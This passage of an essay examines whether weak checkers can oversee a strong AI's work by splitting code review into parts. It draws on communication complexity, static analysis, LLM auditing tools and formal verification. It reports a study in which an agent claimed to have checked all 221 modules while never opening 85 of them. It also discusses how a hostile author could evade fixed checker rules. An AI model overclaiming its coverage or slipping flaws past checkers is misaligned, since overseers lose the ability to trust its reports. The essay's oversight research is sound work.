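Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on theories of the brain, compared ordinary thinking to a team meeting. You might sit quietly for most of it, then speak up when someone suggests an idea that you tried last week without success. He wrote that factored cognition is like arriving, presenting your report and leaving, so you miss anything said later that would have jogged your memory.

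Byrnes thinks a single mind is full of such listeners. A programmer can safely rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because other pieces of knowledge come to mind when an exception might apply. One is triggered by a file path, another by code that draws windows and buttons, and another by a call to the operating system, so the programmer doesn't have to go through a list of exceptions.

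For interaction flaws, this may be the sceptics' most important objection. A reviewer who read the thruster module in the morning and the navigation module in the afternoon might see "newtons" and remember having seen "pounds-force", without being asked to check units. If two workers split the job, each sees only one of the units, so neither can notice the mismatch from memory. The objection is about ability, and it applies even if both workers are honest and make no mistakes in their own modules.

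The shared memory that Zhu describes would help somewhat. The first worker could record that the force is in pounds, and the second could look it up. But the second worker would have to suspect that there was something to find before looking it up, whereas it could be reminded without suspecting anything. A worker who read every note might be reminded in the way Byrnes describes, but the notes for a large system could be too long for one weak model to take in.

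Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition. He agreed when another writer told him that a problem with the approach isn't necessarily unsolvable. A single mind has limits too, since a reviewer who reads a million lines of code will have forgotten many of them by the end.

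## The view that it depends on how much the parts must tell one another

Christiano and his critics argue mostly about how long the workers have, what they can remember, and whether anyone can mislead them. On a third view, the system under review matters at least as much. If its parts affect one another only through a few simple facts, workers can exchange those facts and lose little by splitting up. If almost any detail of one part might matter to another, workers have to exchange nearly everything, and splitting the work becomes inefficient or fails.

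### Rooms and cubicles

The classic statement of this idea is the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each one. He claimed that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so their internal details hardly affect it.

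His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track later changes, so a building with 20 rooms of 10 cubicles needs 20 thermometers instead of 200.

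A room's temperature therefore summarizes the room very well. But the weak leaks between rooms, which hardly mattered in the first few hours, eventually determine the temperature everywhere. A reviewer who ignored weak links could be right about every part for a while and still be wrong about the whole system. The Mars Climate Orbiter's case was somewhat similar, since each thruster firing added only a small error to its estimated course.

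Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems. He thought they were common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on smaller stable assemblies. He also proposed an "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions. Reviewers make a similar assumption when they skip most of the 19,900 pairs of modules in a 200-module system.

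A security review needs more than a tolerable description, though. A harmful interaction can use a link that is almost always idle and so looks weak on average. Simon himself noted that an outline of a system has no place for relations between a detail of one part and a detail of another, so people tend to lose that information. Many interaction flaws occur in those relations.

Some systems also have a part that connects to nearly everything. In Simon's account of the economy, consumption has such strong links to most industries that he had to adjust his definition. A shared database can play the same role in a program. Later work on social systems has made his picture look "significantly incomplete", according to *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post that compares it with newer theories of complex adaptive systems.

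### How much each worker may see

Even if a system divides well, people have to decide how much of it to show each worker. In 2018 the AI safety researcher William Saunders pointed out that Christiano's readers could be picturing two quite different schemes. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a worker has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as that allows, and delegates the rest. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a worker reads only messages from a limited set and passes on anything longer unread.

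Christiano had felt fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ possible questions and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that the smaller set would let a worker read about 10 words of ordinary English, or 6 pixels of a picture in 16 shades of grey. The larger set would allow about 38 words or 24 pixels, which is still too little to read a program function of any significant length.

Limiting what each worker sees is meant to keep out complicated messages that might mislead a careful worker. In a high-bandwidth scheme, a bigger tree has more workers who might be the first to be misled by such a message and pass it on. With a limited set of messages, people could in principle list the worker's response to each one in a table and check them.

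Low-bandwidth workers are safer but more limited, because they can't do any task that no arrangement of table lookups could do. Saunders concluded that people would have to work out explicitly how to reason about a problem before the AI could learn to do so, because the workers could no longer rely on their ordinary human understanding. Realizing this made him more nervous about Christiano's approach. He also warned against assuming that a single scheme could have both the natural feel of the high-bandwidth version and the security of the low-bandwidth one.

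Christiano tested the narrow view with a game suggested by Geoffrey Irving. Two players argue about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. But both players have seen the whole picture and can choose which details to bring up, which no low-bandwidth checker of a large program could do.

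In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credited Wei Dai with the example of the translator who loses French. Dai's reply, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), argued that workers who see only fragments would lose understanding as well as skill. They would read requests too literally because, like people with a shallow grasp of a language, they often wouldn't notice that a sentence was ambiguous. They could ask outside experts for help, but Dai thought long questions might corrupt the expert and short ones would leave out information the expert needs.

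Christiano thought such misreadings made a checker less competent, not less trustworthy, but they could still make it miss a flaw. One participant in the discussion was unsure whether any middle setting would make workers both safe enough and capable enough.

The right setting probably varies with the work. In another exchange with Christiano, a commenter cited the simplex method, a standard way of solving certain optimization problems. A single table of numbers records all its progress, so a worker can do one step and hand over the table. The commenter suspected that in creative science, a newcomer might spend a week learning what others had found and then be replaced before adding anything. Christiano asked for a specific piece of scientific understanding that short-lived workers could not divide among themselves, and held that they could divide anything people can formalise. Neither measured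 how much the workers would have to pass on.

### Two reviewers, half the data each

Theoretical computer scientists measure how much information must be exchanged in a field called *communication complexity*. Two parties each hold half of the data and must compute an answer that depends on both halves. Each can compute for as long as it likes, and only the bits they exchange are counted. The field's best-known problem is *set disjointness*, which is deciding whether two sets have no elements in common. *The Story of Set Disjointness* (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, 2010) surveys the research on it.

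Suppose two modules share four settings, numbered 1 to 4. One reviewer knows which settings the first module changes, and another knows which ones the second module needs to stay fixed. If the first module changes settings 1 and 4, there is no clash when the second needs 2 and 3 fixed, but there is one when it needs 3 and 4 fixed. The reviewers can check this with five bits: the first sends 1001, with one digit per setting, and the second uses one more bit to say whether there is a clash.

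A method that is always right needs at least five bits. There are 16 cases in which the second module needs exactly the settings that the first leaves alone, so the two never clash. If two of these cases, {1, 4} with {2, 3} and {1, 2} with {3, 4}, led to the same exchange of messages, the reviewers would also produce that exchange when the first has {1, 4} and the second has {3, 4}, because each knows only its own list. They would then report "no clash", which is wrong because both lists contain 4. The same problem arises for any two of the 16 cases, so each case needs a different exchange. The cases with a clash need at least one more, which makes 17, and four bits allow only 16.

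By the same argument, *n* settings require at least *n* + 1 bits. That is also enough for any yes-or-no question of this kind, since one party can send all its settings and the other can reply with the answer.

Randomness barely helps, because the number of bits the reviewers must exchange still grows in proportion to *n* even if they may toss coins and give a wrong answer up to a third of the time. One proof that Chattopadhyay and Pitassi present uses pairs of lists that share either nothing or exactly one item, because these two cases are hard to tell apart. *Set Disjointness*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, explains that no method beats sending the whole list by more than a constant factor.

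Checking whether two files are identical is very different. The reviewers pick a random selection of positions in the file, and each works out whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If the files are identical, the results always match. If they differ anywhere, the results disagree half the time. After 20 such comparisons, the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a million, however long the files are. (The selection has to be unpredictable, because an author who knew it beforehand could make changes that it would miss.)

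So two reviewers can confirm with a short message that they have the same interface specification. Checking whether one module does anything that breaks something the other relies on may take a message about as long as a full list of what the first module does. Many interaction flaws call for this second kind of check.

Reviewers need to exchange far fewer bits when the lists are short. If each module touches only ten of a million settings, a reviewer can name those ten in 20 bits each, or 200 bits in all. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007) gives a smaller upper bound for this case, which grows with the number of items on each list and not with the total number of settings. This is good support for the third view, because designers can often limit how many things cross a boundary.

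The amount of communication needed also depends on how the lists were produced. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi report that if the two lists are random and independent, about √*n* log *n* bits are enough to get the right answer most of the time. For a million settings, that is roughly 20,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. The bound proportional to *n* depends on the lists being related. Modules written by separate teams may be closer to the independent case, but a hostile author who writes both can try to create the harder one.

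### What the bound leaves open

The theorem sets a minimum on how much the parties must communicate, but a tree of workers can still reach the answer by exchanging a great many short messages. With a million settings, 250,000 workers could each compare four, and others could combine the replies two at a time until one answer remained. No worker would read more than a few digits. So although set disjointness requires a lot of communication, it is very easy to decompose, provided that somebody has listed the settings and thought of the question.

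The theorem also assumes that neither party can look at the other's half. A worker with pointers into both modules can look up the relevant lines. But the theory places no limit on how much computation each party can do, so a problem that needs only a short message may still be too hard for a weak model.

A single reader faces a similar limit. The *Set Disjointness* notes show that a program that reads a long sequence once, from start to finish, and must report whether any item appears twice needs memory in proportion to the number of possible items. If it needed less, two parties who each held a list could solve set disjointness with less communication than the problem requires. The first would run the program on its list and send the contents of the program's memory to the second, who would finish the run on the other list. A strong model that reads a system once is in much the same position,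 so on problems like this its advantage comes from how much it can hold in memory.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of analysis to language models that each receive part of an input. Looking up one fact takes almost no communication, no matter how many models share the data. Deciding whether a long string contains an even number of 1s takes more messages but less time as models are added. Following a chain of facts, as in "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", takes more messages as the chain grows, and in the worst case extra models save no time. Tracing a value through several modules is a task of this kind.

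Asking the right question can greatly reduce communication. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) considers one agent with a table of yes-or-no entries and another that knows which entry it needs. With 1,024 entries, the second agent can ask in 10 bits and get a one-bit answer. If the first agent has to send a message without knowing the question, the number of bits it needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the table. This is close to Byrnes's objection, since a worker who doesn't suspect a clash of units won't ask about units.

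Present models often fall far short of what the bounds show a well-organised group could do. When Chu and Shen sent a model the whole table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, though it got all 25 right when they gave it more room to reason. In the tests in *Silo-Bench* (2026), teams of two agents lost 15–49% of the success rate that one agent achieved with all the data. On the harder tasks, teams of 50 lost 80–100%.

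### Where the three views part

One disagreement is over whether short summaries are enough. Chu and Shen give a small example in which they are not. One agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both will always say 50%, so nobody learns whether the order was right. In a larger test of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications did so in all 60.

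*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a dispute over the same question. Tran and Kiela argue that, for the same amount of reasoning, a single agent uses information more efficiently than agents that pass each other summaries. But another team completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate agent. The two results are compatible if each step needs only a little information from the one before. Program analysts have long worked with summaries of procedures, so they have some idea of when a short summary is enough.

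The views also differ on whether a system is correct if each of its parts is. Yudkowsky denies that this holds in general, and Christiano agrees but expects a good decomposition to compensate. On the third view, it holds when the standard for each part covers everything the other parts rely on, and somebody has ruled out any other way for the parts to interact. Small errors about the parts also matter, so theorists of debate look for stable decompositions, in which such errors don't overturn the conclusion.

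The last disagreement is over who does the joining step. Christiano would give it to more workers, while the sceptics think that some of it needs a single worker who can see the whole problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that when many workers report to a single manager, the manager may have too much to read. They suggest combining the reports in stages, so that nobody has to read them all. That would work well for adding up currents, but at each stage someone might leave out a dull fact that a later worker needs. The people in charge could instead give all the reports to the strong model, but then they would be relying on the model whose honesty they wanted to check.

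## Whether a short summary of each part is enough: evidence from program analysis

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Many companies search large programs for faults with static analysis tools, called analysers. Programmers divide programs into *procedures* (also called functions), which are named pieces of code that other code can call. An analyser that examines one procedure at a time has much the same problem as a group of weak models that each check one part. Analysers follow fixed rules, so researchers can prove what a given kind of summary keeps and loses, which nobody can yet do for a summary written by a language model.

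Within one procedure, an analyser maps the order in which steps can run and tracks facts along that map, such as "x may be null" (x may hold no value). Calls between procedures make this harder. Suppose a procedure returns whatever it receives, and the program calls it in two places, first with a valid record and then with null. If the analyser simply joins the procedures' maps, it can follow null in from the second call and back out to the first, and so warn of a crash that can't happen. Procedures can also call themselves, which creates infinitely many paths, and some programs choose which procedure to call only while they are running.

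### Two ways to follow a call

Sharir and Pnueli's *Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis* (1978, published as a book chapter in 1981) described two solutions. In the first, the analyser attaches to each fact a *call string*, a list of the calls still in progress. When a procedure finishes, the analyser returns the fact only to the latest call on its list. In the second, the analyser works out once how a procedure turns facts at its start into facts at its end, then applies this summary wherever the program calls the procedure.

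In a chain of 11 procedures where each of the first ten calls the next in two places, the last procedure can be reached in 1,024 ways, each with its own call string, but the whole chain needs only 11 summaries. If a procedure calls itself, the strings can grow without limit, so analysts often keep only the last few calls and accept that the analysis will return some facts to the wrong call site. Summaries avoid this problem as long as the list of possible facts is finite, but someone has to choose that list beforehand.

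### A crash two calls away

Suppose a website has three procedures. `find_user` takes a user's number and returns that user's record, or null if there is none. `get_contact` calls `find_user` and returns the result unchanged. `send_notice` calls `get_contact` and reads the email address from the record. If a user has closed their account, `find_user` returns null, `get_contact` passes it on, and `send_notice` crashes.

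Each procedure looks acceptable on its own. Many programmers return null for an unknown number, and `send_notice` would work if it always received a record. The reviewer of `send_notice` sees only a call to `get_contact`, so whether they find the fault depends on the summary they have of `get_contact`.

| Procedure | Summary that exposes the fault | Shorter summary that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| `find_user` | Returns the user's record, or null if there is none | Returns the user's record |
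| `get_contact` | Returns the user's record, or null if there is none | Returns the user's record |

The shorter summary is right for every user with an open account, and most readers would think it a fair description. But one short summary is enough to hide the fault. If `get_contact` has only a short summary, a perfect summary of `find_user` won't help, because the reviewer of `send_notice` never sees it.

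*VULPO* (2025) describes a very similar fault in a Linux driver. The driver calls a helper, which calls another helper that can return null when memory runs out. The driver then uses the result without checking it. Small models such as Qwen3-4B consistently judged such code safe when they saw only the driver's procedure. The model identified the missing check when it also saw the code of both helpers.

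Sometimes a summary has to include the fact that two outcomes can occur together. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in the libgit2 library that could return a success code while setting its result to null. The caller checked for an error, found none, and used the result. A summary listing "may return success" and "may produce null" separately would be accurate, but the caller's reviewer needs to know that both can happen in the same call.

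### Facts as places on a map

*Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) turns the search for such faults into a search for paths through a graph. The analyst chooses a finite list of facts. For every step of the program, the graph has one node for each fact and one more for "always true". The analyser draws an arrow from one node to another if the first fact being true before a step makes the second true after it.

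For example, the step `y = x` gives an arrow from "x may be null" to "y may be null". A step that returns null gives an arrow from "always true" to "the result may be null". If the program checks whether x is null and stops if it is, no arrow carries "x may be null" past the check.

Calls and returns also have arrows, which work like brackets. The arrow from call number 7 into a procedure is an opening bracket marked 7, and the arrow from the procedure's end back to that call is a closing bracket marked 7. The analyser ignores any route that enters a procedure from call 7 and returns to call 9, because its brackets don't match. To find out whether `send_notice` can crash, the analyser checks whether an allowed route leads from "always true" at the start of the program to "the record may be null" at the step that reads the email address.

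With summaries, the analyser doesn't have to follow the same route again. When it finds a route from a fact at the start of a procedure to a fact at its end, it draws a shortcut across the calls to that procedure where the starting fact can arise. In the example, it finds a route through `find_user` from "always true" to "the result may be null", and draws a shortcut across the call in `get_contact`. This completes a similar route through `get_contact`, so the analyser draws a shortcut across the call in `send_notice`. There the route reaches the step that reads the email address, and the analyser reports a possible crash without having to examine all three procedures together.

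The method takes time at most proportional to E × D³, where E is the number of connections between steps in the program and D is the number of facts. If D stays the same, a program ten times as long takes at most about ten times as long to analyse, but ten times as many facts can take a thousand times as long. Asking more kinds of question about the code can therefore add much more time than covering more code.

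For problems that fit the method, the analyser gets exactly the answers it would get by following every allowed route separately. Splitting the program into procedures loses nothing, which strongly supports the view that decomposition can work. But the method requires a finite list of facts, and each new fact must follow from at most one earlier fact. The missing record meets this second condition, but a fault that occurs only when a file is closed and a certain setting is on does not.

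An analyst can work around this by treating "closed with the setting on" as a single fact. But 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and the upper bound on running time grows with the cube of D. So the method handles faults that travel from part to part well, but is much less effective for faults that need several conditions at once.

### What no analyser can do

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is always the same. Any analyser that looks for crashes must therefore sometimes miss one, give a false positive or fail to finish. The same limit applies to a strong model that reads the whole program at once, so the theorem is no argument against splitting the work.

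In *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, Reps (2000) proved a limit closer to the problem of interaction flaws. Programs store values inside data structures and take them out later. Suppose one procedure stores null in a record's email field and a valid number in its phone field. An analyser that confuses the fields will wrongly warn of a crash when another procedure reads the phone number. To avoid this, it must match each stored value with a read of the same field, and each call with its return.

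Analysers can do either kind of matching exactly, but Reps proved that no algorithm can do both exactly for every program. In *Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis via Linear Conjunctive Language Reachability*, Zhang and Su (2017) describe the problem as matching two interleaved sets of brackets, and note that many analysers match one set exactly and approximate the other. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* proves a similar limit for programs whose parts run at the same time and wait for one another.

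Analysts can still choose which kind of error to accept. If an analyser treats all the fields of a record as one, it keeps every real route and adds some false ones, so the merging causes false positives but no missed faults. If it reports only what it can confirm, it produces fewer false positives but misses more faults. An overseer who fears a hidden flaw would presumably prefer false positives, as long as someone has time to sort through the reports.

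### Writing down what a part needs

A summary can also describe what a procedure needs from the rest of the program. In 2009, Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano, Peter O'Hearn and Hongseok Yang presented *bi-abduction*, a way to work this out automatically. Their paper won a prize ten years later, according to Meta Research's *POPL 2019 Most Influential Paper Award* (2019).

Abduction is reasoning from a conclusion back to an assumption that would support it. When the analyser reaches a call, let A describe the memory it already knows about and B the memory that the called procedure needs. It looks for a missing part M and a leftover part F such that

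A ∗ M ⊢ B ∗ F.

In words, A and M together supply B, with F left over. The symbol ∗ joins descriptions of separate areas of memory, so a change to one area can't affect the other.

Suppose a procedure receives y, creates a new list x, keeps a log, and calls `merge(x, y)`, which needs two separate lists. A describes x and the log, and B describes x and y, so M is "y is a list, separate from x". The analyser adds M to the procedure's summary as a requirement on its callers. F describes the log, which `merge` doesn't touch, so the analyser can keep that description unchanged after the call.

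Bi-abduction lets an analyser start on any procedure without information about how the rest of the program uses it. Separate checkers could work the same way, each reporting what its part supplies and needs, so that the joining step only has to compare the reports. In the thruster example, that step would compare "supplies pounds-force" with "needs newtons". But bi-abduction itself would not infer that a module needs newtons, because its logic describes only memory and so it infers only needs that concern memory.

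### Infer and Zoncolan

Facebook's analyser, Infer, uses bi-abduction. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports a 2017 review of faults that developers had fixed in several categories. In some categories, including null values and security problems, more than half of the fixes were for faults that spanned procedures, which an analyser confined to single procedures would have missed. The share among all faults in the code is unknown, because the review covered only faults that somebody had found and fixed.

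Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) likewise reports that such faults made up the majority of several types of bug that Infer had found. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which used the result of a procedure call even though that result could be a null from four calls further down. Infer's full explanation of the fault had 61 steps, but to find it, Infer needed only a summary of the called procedure that included null as a possible result.

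The approach also works on very large codebases. Zoncolan, another Facebook analyser, follows untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, to places where it could do harm. It could analyse more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server. It visits each procedure only a few times and can work on many procedures at once.

Measuring what the analysers miss is harder. The same article notes that nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered, and it makes no claims about miss rates. It does report that Zoncolan found 43.3% of severe security bugs, so more than half were found in other ways, and that people had observed about 11 faults that Zoncolan missed. But those 11 include only vulnerabilities in categories that Zoncolan already covered, so a fault of a kind that nobody had written a rule for would not count as a miss.

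Infer's search for data races shows how a verdict on one part of a program can change when the program grows. A data race occurs when two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same memory and at least one changes it. In one example, Infer correctly reported no race between a read and a write, because both ran on the same thread. After the program gained procedures that conflicted with the original ones, Infer reported races. A checker that approved the original code would have been correct at the time, but its approval would have been out of date after the addition.

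### Language models that read one function at a time

Since 2025, researchers have built similar systems in which language models replace some or all of the fixed rules. One of these, RepoAudit (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. RepoAudit starts from a possible source of trouble, such as a null value. The model reads the function that contains the value and reports where the value can go and under which conditions. If the value leaves the function, the model reads the next function the value reaches. A shared memory stores each finding.

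RepoAudit has an explicit step that joins the findings into one path and then asks the model whether the conditions along it can all hold. For example, one function might produce null only when a setting is off, and another might use the value only when the setting is on, so the null value can't cause a crash. A second check, by ordinary software, removes findings that contradict the order in which the code runs. Without these checks, false positives rose from 11 to 38.

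In 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, RepoAudit reported 40 real faults and 11 false ones, a precision (the share of reports that are real) of 78%. Twenty-one of the real faults spanned more than one function. RepoAudit cost about $2.54 per project. Infer found seven real faults in the same projects, though it couldn't handle seven of the 15. With three other models, RepoAudit's precision was between 82% and 88%.

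Guo and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the functions on each faulty path at once. It found only 10 of the 40 faults, and only one when it saw just the function where the fault took effect. RepoAudit, which reads one function at a time, had found all 40. Byrnes's picture of a single well-informed mind would suggest the opposite, that reading the relevant code together works better. But the comparison included only faults that RepoAudit had already found, so the other methods had no chance to find any it had missed. A stronger model might also make better use of the whole path.

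RepoAudit found all 21 faults that earlier researchers had reported in these projects, but this doesn't show how many unreported faults it missed. It also follows a value through at most four functions, so it would probably have missed the OpenSSL null, which came from four calls below the function that used it.

Writing summaries only when they are needed greatly reduces the number of model calls. LLMDFA, an earlier system, summarizes functions first and connects the results later. Even when Guo and colleagues limited it to functions on paths known to be faulty, it needed on average 165 times as many model calls as RepoAudit. When it summarized every function that a suspicious value might reach, it needed 1,737 times as many.

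*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether summaries help a model identify vulnerable functions. GPT-4.1 writes short security profiles of the functions around the one under review and selects the most relevant profiles. A smaller model, trained for the task, then decides whether the function is vulnerable. On PrimeVul, a set of functions of which half are vulnerable, the smaller model was right 68% of the time but missed nearly a third of the vulnerable functions. The best model that saw only the function was right 57% of the time.

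Adding the surrounding code without selecting or summarizing it lowered that best model's accuracy from 57% to 54%. Summaries alone didn't help strong code models either, and accuracy improved only once the researchers also trained the judge to reason about the summaries. So a good summary may not help a checker that hasn't been trained to use it. The result also doesn't show that trusted weak models can match a strong one, because the stronger model wrote the summaries that the weaker one relied on.

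Lira and colleagues gave four fairly cheap models code from neighbouring functions and found no consistent benefit. On the same set of functions, GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of vulnerabilities when given each function alone and 54% when also given the functions each one called. Two other models stayed above 95%. But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results show that extra code can change a model's answers, but not whether it improves the model's analysis of the code.

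### A summary can copy the fault

The source of a summary matters as well as its length. FM-Agent (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) writes a description of what each function needs and guarantees, then checks the function against it. The paper's example comes from a C compiler that a coding agent wrote. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, but this wrongly rejects real keywords such as `nullptr`.

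When a model summarized this function from its code, it described the 16-character rule as intended behaviour, so checking the code against that summary would have revealed no mismatch. FM-Agent instead works out what the function should do from the functions that call it. They rely on it to recognise every keyword, which it doesn't do. With this method, FM-Agent found 522 new faults in programs of up to 143,000 lines, which their developers had already tested.

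If several functions call the same function, FM-Agent uses a model to merge the callers' expectations, rephrasing them where they might conflict. This could hide a mismatch between callers. If one caller expects pounds-force and another expects newtons, rephrasing their expectations to agree could remove the only sign of the flaw. An overseer would want the merging step to report such conflicts before trying to resolve them.

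### What happens when a model gets the whole program

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests how many faults coding agents can find in whole programs. The researchers collected 2,457 faults that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, and gave agents the code from before the fixes. A single agent reviewing an entire project found fewer than 1% of these faults. The researchers then split the projects into 740 smaller reviews, each with a few files, a shared description of the project and short extracts from connected code. In these reviews, GPT-5.6 Luna found 7.6% of the faults and GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8%, the best result.

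This is weaker evidence for splitting than it first appears. The single agents stopped after reporting very few faults, while the 740 smaller reviews did much more work, which raised the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna from about $1 to $15. Each smaller review could also open any file in the project, so the agents weren't limited to their assigned part. The result shows that agents work more thoroughly when they have a small assignment, but it is less informative about how they would manage with summaries alone.

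Most of the gain came from splitting the review by files. Given only a list of files to review, Luna found 5.8% of the faults. Adding the shared description, extracts and better instructions raised this by less than two percentage points. The smaller reviews also produced many reports that matched none of the maintainers' fixes, but a panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of these as real faults.

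Mistakes visible in a few lines made up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons accounted for 19% of reports but only 10% of fixes. Missing code for a type of input that the program was supposed to support accounted for 8% of reports and 18% of fixes. To notice that such code is missing, a reviewer has to know from elsewhere what the program is supposed to support. This fits the worry that checkers assigned a part will mostly find faults inside it, although these agents could open every file and may have missed other faults for different reasons.

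### Questions nobody foresaw

For an overseer, the main lesson from program analysis is that a summary helps with the questions it was designed to answer. Summaries that record whether a function's result may be null let an analyser find null-related crashes across millions of lines of code, but they don't help it find mismatched units unless they also record units.

Zoncolan's developers began with Facebook engineers' list of severe security bugs and asked how an analyser could have caught each one. When engineers find a new kind of vulnerability, the developers consider adding a rule for it. Such rules work well for faults that recur but give much less protection against a hostile author who knows them.

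One remedy is to let checkers return to the code. RepoAudit does this when a value leaves a function, and *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) lets a model request related code whenever a verdict depends on it. In one of the paper's cases, a function reads past the end of a buffer, and the evidence is in a type definition and a caller. A checker that can return to the code doesn't depend on a summary for every detail, but Byrnes's objection still applies because the checker has to determine when to look.

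Language models have an advantage here because they can record things that nobody put on a list. Paina and colleagues asked for faults in general and sorted the varied faults they received, together with the maintainers' fixes, into 33 types. A model that summarizes the thruster module might well mention pounds-force without being asked. Program analysis doesn't rule out such lucky inclusions, but its proofs don't cover them.

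An overseer also couldn't count on getting the same details each time. In PROBE, an average of only 57% of the faults that one run of Luna reported also appeared in another. An analyser with fixed rules would normally give the same answer to the same question. More runs can help. Five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of the maintainers' faults, compared with about 16% for one run.

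But different models tend to overlook the same faults. Other models found a fault 87% of the time when all nine of a set of Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none had. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern that checkers may make related mistakes, and suggests that using several different models would only partly solve this problem.

A model's account of its own work can also mislead about how much it has checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four faults the researchers had planted. A joining step that relied on such a report would treat unread modules as safe. Records of which files each checker opened would be a better guide to coverage than the checker's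 own description.

Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that a model should write down the missing context as a small program and leave judgements about behaviour to an analyser. Its system, EVIDENT, dismisses a warning only when it has evidence, and people can check the model's assumptions separately. The analyser's answer then has a firmer basis but still depends on those assumptions. If the model wrongly assumes that `get_contact` always returns a record, the analyser will correctly conclude that `send_notice` is safe under that assumption.

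*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) gives some idea of what program analysis and a model's direct search each contribute. An agent described what functions needed and guaranteed, and supplied stand-ins for their surroundings. An analyser then ran the functions with symbols in place of actual values, so one run could cover many inputs. Across eleven web applications, the analyser found 221 faults that the researchers could reproduce. The agent's underlying model, asked to look for faults directly, found 1,824 but missed a third of the analyser's 221, mostly ones that occurred only for unusual inputs.

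## Whether parts that are each correct make a correct whole: evidence from formal verification

Analysers such as Infer look for particular kinds of fault and can miss some. In *formal verification*, by contrast, people write a *specification*, an exact statement of what a program must do, and prove mathematically that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. If the proof passes and its assumptions are true, the program has no fault that would violate the specification.

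A proof checker is about as weak as a checker can be, since it checks one step at a time and has no information about the program's purpose. But a proof is valid if every step is valid, so checking each step is enough to check the whole proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This means a strong model can write the proof without being trusted, as long as the checker is trusted.

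This strongly supports checking work in parts. Wentworth's objection that someone can understand every piece of a system without understanding the system is weaker here, because the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the whole proof. But the guarantee covers only the stated property and the parts of the system that the proof describes.

### Proving one part on assumptions about another

Proving a large system correct in one piece can be impractical, so engineers often use *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They prove that one part is correct on certain assumptions about the others, then prove that the others satisfy those assumptions. Researchers write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two parts, M₁ and M₂, the basic rule is:

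if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means no assumption is needed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together. In words, if M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, and M₂ always guarantees A, then the two together guarantee P.

In the spacecraft example, M₁ is the navigation module, which estimates the change in speed by multiplying the thruster's force by the length of the burn and dividing by the craft's mass. M₂ is the module that reports the force. The property P is that the estimate is within 1% of the true change, and the assumption A is that every number M₂ sends is the force in newtons, to within 1%.

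The proof about M₁ is easy. The estimate is proportional to the force, so if the force is within 1%, the estimate is too (taking the mass and the length of the burn as exact). The proof about M₂ fails because when the thruster pushes with 10 pounds-force, M₂ sends the number 10, but the true force is about 44.5 newtons. The mismatch between the two modules therefore shows up as a failed proof about M₂, and neither prover had to read the other's module.

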